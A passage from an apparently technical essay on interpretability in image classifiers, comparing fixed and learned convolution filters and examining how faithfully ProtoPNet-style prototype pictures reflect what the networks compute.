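Of the 6,624 positions in the network, 4,176 (63%) hold a plain blur, 14% hold the sharpening filter, and 1,533 (23%) hold a derivative. These layers are therefore not mainly edge detectors, even though six of the eight shapes are derivatives. Vertical derivatives are more than twice as common as horizontal ones (1,080 to 453), possibly because photographs have a consistent top and bottom but no consistent left and right.

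The training experiment also relied more on learned filters than "eight fixed filters" suggests. Lindeberg and colleagues matched every filter of a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the nearest of the eight designed filters and put that designed filter in the same position. The other weights started from a network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The ordinary convolutions that condense the input pixels and shrink the feature maps remained trainable.

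The copied assignment of filters may not matter much, since shuffling learned filters across layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points in the earlier transfer experiment. However, that experiment used half of ImageNet, and the shuffling preserved the total numbers of blurs and derivatives, which a designer starting from scratch would also have to guess.

### Gabor filters in front of a network

A more traditional approach keeps the network unchanged and filters the image first. Morita and Okuno photographed ten objects from four distances, trained networks on the pictures from one distance and tested them on the other three. They applied Gabor filters to the pictures and split each response into a positive and a negative channel before passing it to the network.

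AlexNet gained the most. Its accuracy, averaged over the four training distances, rose from 61.9% to 66.0% with one set of four orientations, and to 68.6% with two sets that differed in scale and phase. The same two sets raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.4% for ResNet18 and from 87.4% to 88.9% for the compact network MobileNetV2, but Morita and Okuno found neither difference significant. With a single set, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 88.2%.

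Gabor filters therefore helped a shallow network generalise from few viewing conditions, while the deeper networks could apparently learn what they needed. The filters were placed before each network's trainable first layer and did not replace it. They also turned one grey image into 8 or 16 channels, as random filters would have. Without a control that uses random filters, it is unclear how much of AlexNet's gain comes from the Gabor shape.

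### Sixteen edge filters against sixteen random ones

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, included a random control. They rebuilt ResNet18 so that every filter larger than one pixel came from a fixed list of 16 edge and line filters, each 3 by 3 pixels. Only the mixing of channels and the final classifier remained trainable, which left 13% of the usual number of weights. Both networks started from random weights.

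| Images | Training images | Fixed filters | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% |

The fixed filters gave the largest gains on the two smallest collections, which agrees with the results for the master key filters. The results on birds, however, do not fit a simple rule based on the amount of data.

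On the flower images, Linse and colleagues replaced the 16 edge filters with 16 frozen random ones. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 74.0%, close to that of the ordinary ResNet18. Both versions have the same number of trainable weights, so having fewer weights to train does not fully explain the edge filters' advantage. Part of the advantage could come from the edge filters' weights adding up to zero, if the random filters' weights did not.

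Making the filters trainable hardly changed the result. Training reached 74.5% when it started from random filters and 80.1% when it started from edge filters. With about 2,000 pictures, training evidently did not find filters as useful as the designed ones, although the network was free to learn them.

The 16 filters are less restrictive than they may seem, because they span the whole eight-dimensional space of 3 by 3 filters whose weights add up to zero. In the first layer, each colour channel passes through all 16, so a weighted sum of their responses, taken before the nonlinear step, can reproduce any filter in that space. In later layers, each channel passes through only one filter, and the network depends on the mixing of channels between layers. The design also needed a blur before its shortcut connections skipped every second position, and without it accuracy on the flowers was only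 72.4%.

Random filters also work better when there are more of them. Linse and colleagues report that Gavrikov and Keuper trained networks to combine fixed random filters, and that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as they added channels, which gave each layer more filters to combine.

### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

The replacement experiments are strong evidence that a few designed filters are enough in depthwise layers. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny needs almost none of the detail that distinguishes its 6,624 learned filters, as long as the other weights can adapt. Small irregularities in such a network's filters are therefore unlikely to matter for overall accuracy.

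The fact that networks converge on these particular shapes does not show that the shapes are necessary. Chowers and Weiss found that first layers reach similar energy profiles even when random filters would suffice, so training can favour a pattern that the task does not require.

The drop to 0.1% accuracy with eight random filters is also weaker evidence than it looks. A centred 7 by 7 filter has 48 dimensions, and the closest of eight random filters captures only about 7% of its squared length on average. The substitution therefore removed almost everything the depthwise layers computed, while the rest of the network was still tuned to the old responses. The eight designed filters were far closer to the originals, yet substituting them still lowered accuracy by 17 points before the network was retrained.

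Neither ImageNet study trained the same network with eight frozen random filters, which would be the direct counterpart to the flower test. A second control would keep the blurs and the sharpening filter but replace the 1,533 derivatives with more blurs. If accuracy stayed above 82% after training, these layers would not need edge-like filters. The ordinary convolutions at the start and between the stages could still compare neighbouring positions, so a full test of whether the network needs edge detectors would have to restrict them too.

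## What looking at prototypes shows and what it misses

Printing a network's prototypes and looking at them is easy, whereas retraining the network with different filters takes a lot of computing. People use the prints to try to work out which templates the network stores, which inputs activate each template, and which templates the output depends on. A print can be accurate about what is stored but misleading about the other two. In the network that Thomure and colleagues tested, for example, some prototypes were parts of faces and responded to faces, but random prototypes told the two faces apart equally well.

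### When a picture is a faithful record

A printed prototype accurately shows what a system stores if the system compares the prototype directly with pixels, the viewer knows the similarity function, and the print shows the whole set of prototypes at its true contrast. K-means centroids and the version of Classification-by-Components without a CNN can meet these conditions.

The viewer needs to know the similarity function because two detectors with the same printed prototype can differ greatly in how sharply they are tuned. Suppose the prototype p is a smooth ramp from dark to bright, scaled to length 1, and the input x is the same ramp turned by 30 degrees. A filter that takes their dot product responds at cos 30°, or 87% of its maximum. The similarity function that Thomure and colleagues used, exp(−5‖x − p‖²), drops to 26% of its maximum for the same two patches.

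Showing the whole set of filters guards against a misleading selection. About a quarter of Bell and Sejnowski's filters had no orientation, and a figure of twenty chosen filters could omit them all. Printing the filters at true contrast shows which are weak and which are strong. The two can look alike in Kihara and colleagues' pictures, where the contrast was stretched.

When these conditions hold, one can sometimes prove how a system will behave. Saralajew and colleagues did this for models that detect a component w with probability exp(−d(x, w)/σ), where d is the distance and σ sets how fast the probability falls. If the image changes by a vector of length 1, d changes by at most 1 because of the triangle inequality, so the detection probability grows or shrinks by a factor of at most exp(1/σ). With σ = 2, a probability of 0.5 stays between 0.30 and 0.82. Combining these limits across all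 components shows whether any change of this length could alter the predicted class.

A model with 20 whole-digit components, trained to make a related bound as strong as possible, classified 87.8% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and 62.8% remained correct under a set of attacks with changes of length up to 1. The proof covered only 15.2%, because it repeatedly assumes the worst case. If a CNN processes the image first, the same proof limits the effect of changes to the CNN's output, but not of changes to the pixels.

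### Different templates, same computation

Two systems can store different templates and still compute the same thing. For patches of two pixels, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) each copy one pixel. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which look like a brightness detector and an edge detector. For the patch (3, 1), the pixel filters respond with 3 and 1, and the rotated filters with 2.83 and −1.41. A later layer can recover the pixels from the rotated responses, since 0.71 × 2.83 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 3 and 0.71 × 2.83 − 0.71 × 1.41 = 1.

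Both pairs span the same plane, and both have an energy profile of 0.71 for every component. If the system only takes weighted sums of the responses, it can compute exactly the same outputs with either pair, so the edge detector in one of the pictures gives it no extra ability.

A nonlinear step usually breaks this equivalence because it acts on each response separately, so the choice of templates begins to matter. Suppose both systems set negative responses to zero. The pixel filters still distinguish the patch (3, 1) from the uniform patch (2, 2). The rotated filters give 2.83 and 0 for both patches, so no later layer can tell them apart. The rotated filters still detect the reversed edge (1, 3), which gives 2.83 and 1.41.

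In some systems, however, the choice of filters doesn't affect the output. If a system squares the responses and adds them up, it gets 9 + 1 = 10 from the pixel filters and 8 + 2 = 10 from the rotated ones, because the squares always add up to the squared length of the patch.

### A large weight where there is no signal

Even for a single linear filter, the weights don't show where the signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained why in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, which concerns brain recordings but applies equally to pixels. Suppose one pixel contains a signal s plus noise n, and another contains only the same noise:

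x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n

Suppose one pixel contains signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and its neighbour contains only the noise, x₂ = n. The best weights for recovering the signal are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second pixel contains no signal and, if s and n are independent, is uncorrelated with it. The system uses the second pixel to cancel noise, such as the flicker of a lamp that lights both pixels. But printed as a picture, (1, −1) is the smallest possible edge detector, so a viewer would probably conclude that the system looks for a difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

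To find out where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. For a single output w·x, the resulting pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

If s and n are independent and both have variance 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first pixel only. In whitened data Σ is the identity matrix, so the weights and the pattern are the same apart from scale, but they refer to whitened pixels, not the original ones. A network with several nonlinear layers has no single pattern of this kind, because the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image.

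### How ProtoPNet gets its pictures

The templates described so far are grids of pixel weights. Most recent prototype networks instead store latent prototypes, which are lists of numbers in a network's internal feature space and can't be viewed directly as images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which illustrates each prototype with part of a training photograph. Many later networks use the same method.

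Chen and colleagues tested it on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A CNN turns each photograph, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, into a 7 by 7 grid of feature lists. Each species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. If z is the feature list at one position and p a prototype, their similarity is

log((‖z − p‖² + 1)/(‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of Brewer's sparrow. Without ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of 0.02 and 0.31. The score of a species is a weighted sum of all the similarities. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the others, and later training pushes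 the negative weights towards zero.

Prototypes begin as arbitrary vectors. During training, a step called projection replaces each one with the nearest feature list from any training photograph of the same species, so that it exactly equals the CNN's output at one position in that photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the leading class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points. In one of their examples, a very close match between two woodpecker heads contributed 6.5 points, so the theorem covers only predictions with a large lead.

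To display a prototype, the program compares it with its source photograph at all 49 positions and enlarges the resulting 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5% of values. For a new photograph, the user sees a similar box next to the prototype's box, with the similarity score.

ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 above that of the same CNNs without prototypes. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on the test images influenced training in the published code.

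Chen and colleagues argue that such explanations are more faithful than those fitted to a finished network, because the prototypes take part in the classification. This is true of the similarity scores, but the network never uses the boxes. They are drawn afterwards, on the assumption that each position in the 7 by 7 grid depends on the matching part of the photograph.

### Pixels outside the box

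Carmichael and colleagues tested this assumption by calculating each unit's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence it. In most of the CNNs used for such models, every position in the last grid can depend on the entire photograph. Even the smallest average receptive field covered about 70% of the image, while the box marks the top 5% of the map. But a receptive field is only an upper limit, and distant pixels may have little effect in practice.

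Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the most active prototype and drew its box from the top 10% of the map. They then ran an algorithm that altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower the prototype's similarity. If the box contained everything the prototype responds to, the similarity would stay the same.

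| Network | Drop in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The other three networks are later variants of ProtoPNet. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and TesNet measures similarity by a dot product instead of a distance. Sacha and colleagues think the dot product is the main reason for TesNet's small drop in similarity. TesNet's accuracy still fell by almost six points, so a stable match for the strongest prototype does not guarantee a stable prediction. The algorithm searched for harmful changes, so ordinary variation in the background may have much less effect.

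Carmichael and colleagues used a gentler test. They started with an image of random pixels and restored the pixels of a real photograph one by one, beginning with those the similarity map marked as most important, until the prototype's similarity returned to its original value. In a version of their network whose receptive fields averaged 23% of the image, this took 99.9% of the pixels with ProtoPNet's enlarged map, which had evidently ranked some important pixels almost last. It took 21.4% with a map calculated from the receptive fields.

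Patches can also look alike to a person and still be far apart in feature space. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, where both specially crafted noise and ordinary JPEG compression disrupted ProtoPNet's comparisons. So a user who sees two similar bird heads can't assume that the network will give them a high similarity. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to make people aware of these problems, not to reject prototype networks as such.

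### When the best match is outweighed

Saralajew and colleagues criticise the last step, in which a network turns similarities into class scores. PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, multiplies each similarity by a weight that can't be negative but has no upper limit, so a weaker match can add more to a score than a stronger one. After training on birds, its average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At these averages, a similarity of 0.5 to a blue jay prototype adds 7.1 points, while a similarity of 0.8 to a green jay prototype adds 7.0.

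This led PIP-Net to misclassify a fish crow in one photograph as a common raven. The closest match was a feather prototype that correctly pointed to a fish crow, but a weaker match with a hooked beak had a larger weight. A user who saw only the closest match would have expected the model to answer fish crow. Printing each weight beside its similarity would have revealed the problem, so this part of the criticism concerns how the weights are set and displayed.

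The rest of their argument is harder to answer. The similarity is a distance between the outputs of a deep CNN, and nobody can tell from the pictures why two outputs are close. They conclude that calling such a network interpretable is misleading, and that it is at best partially interpretable because users can follow the final step. They say the same of their own deep model.

That model replaces PIP-Net's last layer with weights that sum to 1 for each class and counts the absence of a component as evidence, as in the digit networks. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.8% on birds and from 88.2% to 93.0% on cars. When the weights had to sum to 1 but absence could not count, accuracy was 28.6% on birds and 25.3% on cars. PIP-Net works without using absence, so a network seems to need it only when its weights must sum to 1.

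Another problem is how many prototypes to show. ProtoPNet's designers recommended a fixed number, but the prototypes left out can change the result. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds the most active prototypes one at a time until they guarantee the prediction. A guarantee is possible because each hidden prototype's activation must lie between the lowest possible value, which is 0 for ProtoPNet, and the activation of the least active prototype shown.

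Suppose two classes have three prototypes each, and each prototype contributes only to its own class's score, with weight 1. The prototypes' activations are 6, 4 and 1 for class A and 3, 2.5 and 2 for class B.

| Prototypes shown | Lowest possible score for A | Highest possible score for B | Prediction guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | no |
| 6, 4 | 10 | 12 | no |
| 6, 4, 3 | 10 | 9 | yes |

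Here the user needs to see three prototypes, including one for the losing class. The required number varies by image and isn't known in advance. Soria and colleagues also developed methods for networks with dot-product similarity, where known similarities to some prototypes limit the possible similarities to others. All these guarantees take the CNN's output as given, so they don't show which pixels produced it.

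### What people can tell from the pictures

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people prototypes for ten everyday classes of photographs. Participants guessed the class correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's. But when they were told the class, they rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying it.

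The two results are compatible, since one clear picture of a snowmobile is enough to guess the class even if the other nine are useless. The 98% is also weak evidence about the network, because ProtoPNet's pictures come from photographs of the right class, and random crops from those photographs might have done nearly as well. ProtoTree was at a disadvantage in this test because many classes share the prototypes near the top of its tree.

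An experiment with artificial images is more informative because the experimenters knew what distinguished the classes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues rendered scenes of three-dimensional shapes such as cubes, cones and spheres, with three shapes per class. ProtoPNet classified them accurately, but for one class the boxes marking the prototypes all lay on the background. In a simpler version, each class had two shapes that no other class contained. The experimenters expected one prototype for each shape, but the two prototypes for each class were similar to each other. One shape was enough to tell the classes apart, so the network did not have to learn the other.

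When a box falls on the background, the user can't tell from the picture whether the network classifies by the background or the box is in the wrong place. The box can be misplaced if the receptive field covers the entire image, because the features at an empty position can then contain information about a cube on the other side.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 publications on such networks and found that what a match means is still an open problem. A box around a wing doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, shape or texture. The review cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which ProtoTree assigned similarities between 0.960 and 0.993, on a scale up to 1, to pairs of patches that people may well consider different.

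### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to hide parts of the training photographs. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles with grey or noise so that ProtoPNet could not rely on distant pixels. When they repeated their test, similarity dropped by 5.0% instead of 23.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 76.4% to 78.6%. They also tried penalizing any change in the similarity map when everything outside the marked area is blank. With both measures and a strong penalty, similarity dropped by only 1.7%, but the gain in accuracy disappeared and training took about 40% longer on average.

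Carmichael and colleagues instead limited the receptive field by using fewer layers of the CNN. The table shows results for their network, PixPNet, on birds.

| CNN | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

Only the first row comes close to what most people would call a part of the image. The most accurate version can use every pixel at every position, so its boxes have the same problem as ProtoPNet's. The four CNNs also differ in design, so receptive field may not account for all of the six-point difference.

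A class's prototypes often become near copies of one another, such as several prototypes of the same neck. The network in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring the prototypes of each class to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other.

In the basic version of Jia and colleagues' score, the network squares a patch's responses to all of a class's prototypes and adds them up. This sum stays the same when the whole set of prototypes rotates, so the score alone doesn't determine which of infinitely many sets to print. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which is the same as that of the rotated filters, and add two penalties, one for prototypes that respond over a wide area and one for prototypes that respond in the same places. The full version of the score also gives each prototype its own weight and lets it match at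 a different position, which removes some of the ambiguity.

Consistency measures how reliably each prototype lands on the same labelled part of a bird. ProtoPNet scored 56.0 and the new network scored 76.8. The new network's score fell to 65.0 without the right angles, to 73.2 without the penalty for wide responses, and to 74.6 without the penalty for overlap. With the same CNN, its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet. The new prototypes also got better ratings in an evaluation with 50 people.

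The new prototypes are therefore more distinct and more reliably placed. But they are compact partly because of the penalties, so their neat appearance is not evidence that the network would divide birds into parts without them. Consistency also depends on where in the grid the prototype responds most strongly, and it doesn't measure whether pixels elsewhere affect the match.

### Features that no single unit shows

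Printing a network's units one at a time also relies on each unit standing for one feature. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features rarely occur together. For example, two units can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Someone who looks only at positive responses will find a unit for the first feature and one for the second, but none for the third, even though the third is easy to read from the two units together.

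Sparse autoencoders can find such directions if they learn from the outputs of a trained layer instead of pixels. As in sparse coding, they rebuild each output from a few entries of a large dictionary.

Liv Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Earlier researchers had examined its units one by one and found curve detectors, which respond to curved edges with a particular orientation, but some orientations seemed to be missing. Gorton found curve detectors that filled these gaps. The autoencoders also split some units that respond to several unrelated patterns into simpler features. Someone looking only at single units would have wrongly concluded that the network had no detectors for the missing orientations.

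A page of printed units is therefore not enough to show that a network lacks some detector. Detectors that are found also need careful interpretation, because the user chooses the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and both can affect which features appear. Photographs themselves contain edges and curves, and sparse coding finds edges even in the raw pixels. Training the same autoencoder on a network with random weights would show how many of the features come from the photographs alone. Even a clearly readable feature may not influence the classification.

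### Turning a picture into evidence

A picture of a prototype can suggest that it detects vertical edges. A first test is to measure a tuning curve, the response to a series of patches that differ in only one property. The experimenter would vary the angle, contrast and position of an edge one at a time, then try lines, dots and fine texture of the same contrast. A response that weakens as the edge tilts away from vertical supports the description, but an equally strong response to dots counts against it.

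Artificial patches may not include what a prototype responds to in photographs, so the experimenter should also collect real patches. Experimenters often show only the strongest matches. Suppose 1,000 patches exceed the level at which a detector affects the output, and 300 of them contain a vertical edge. The ten strongest matches could all be perfect vertical edges, yet 70% of the detections would contain no vertical edge. Sampling patches from the whole range of responses avoids this error. Changing an object's surroundings also helps show what a prototype responds to. Schlinge and colleagues tested whether prototypes respond to an animal or its surroundings by dividing animal photographs by colour, so that the backgrounds in the test images differed from those in training.

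Removing a prototype and measuring the change in accuracy for each class tests whether the output depends on it. Setting the prototype's response to zero can give a misleading result when its absence counts as evidence. In the earlier example of a digit classifier, the class "1" required a bar, detected with probability 0.9, and forbade an arc, detected with probability 0.2, for a score of 0.85. Setting the arc's detection to zero raises the score to 0.95, because zero counts as certain absence. Dropping the arc from the average instead gives 0.90. Redundancy can also hide a prototype's importance. If a class has several near copies of one prototype, removing one may change little, so the experimenter should also remove them together.

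Replacing a prototype with an idealised version tests whether its visible shape is what matters. If a clean Gaussian derivative works as well as the learned template, the template's irregularities are unimportant. The result depends on whether the rest of the network is then retrained. When eight designed filters replaced the learned ones in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, accuracy fell sharply, but retraining recovered nearly all of it. The trained network therefore relied on details the designed filters lacked, although a network can learn to do without them.

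Comparing the learned templates with matched random ones, as in the face experiment, shows whether the task needs the learned shapes. To find out whether a particular trained system depends on those shapes, the experimenter must remove or replace them in that system. If the learned set does better than the random one, the experimenter can also rotate the learned set as a whole, which preserves its energy profile but destroys the individual shapes. If accuracy is still lower after retraining the later layers, that is good evidence that the shapes themselves are useful.
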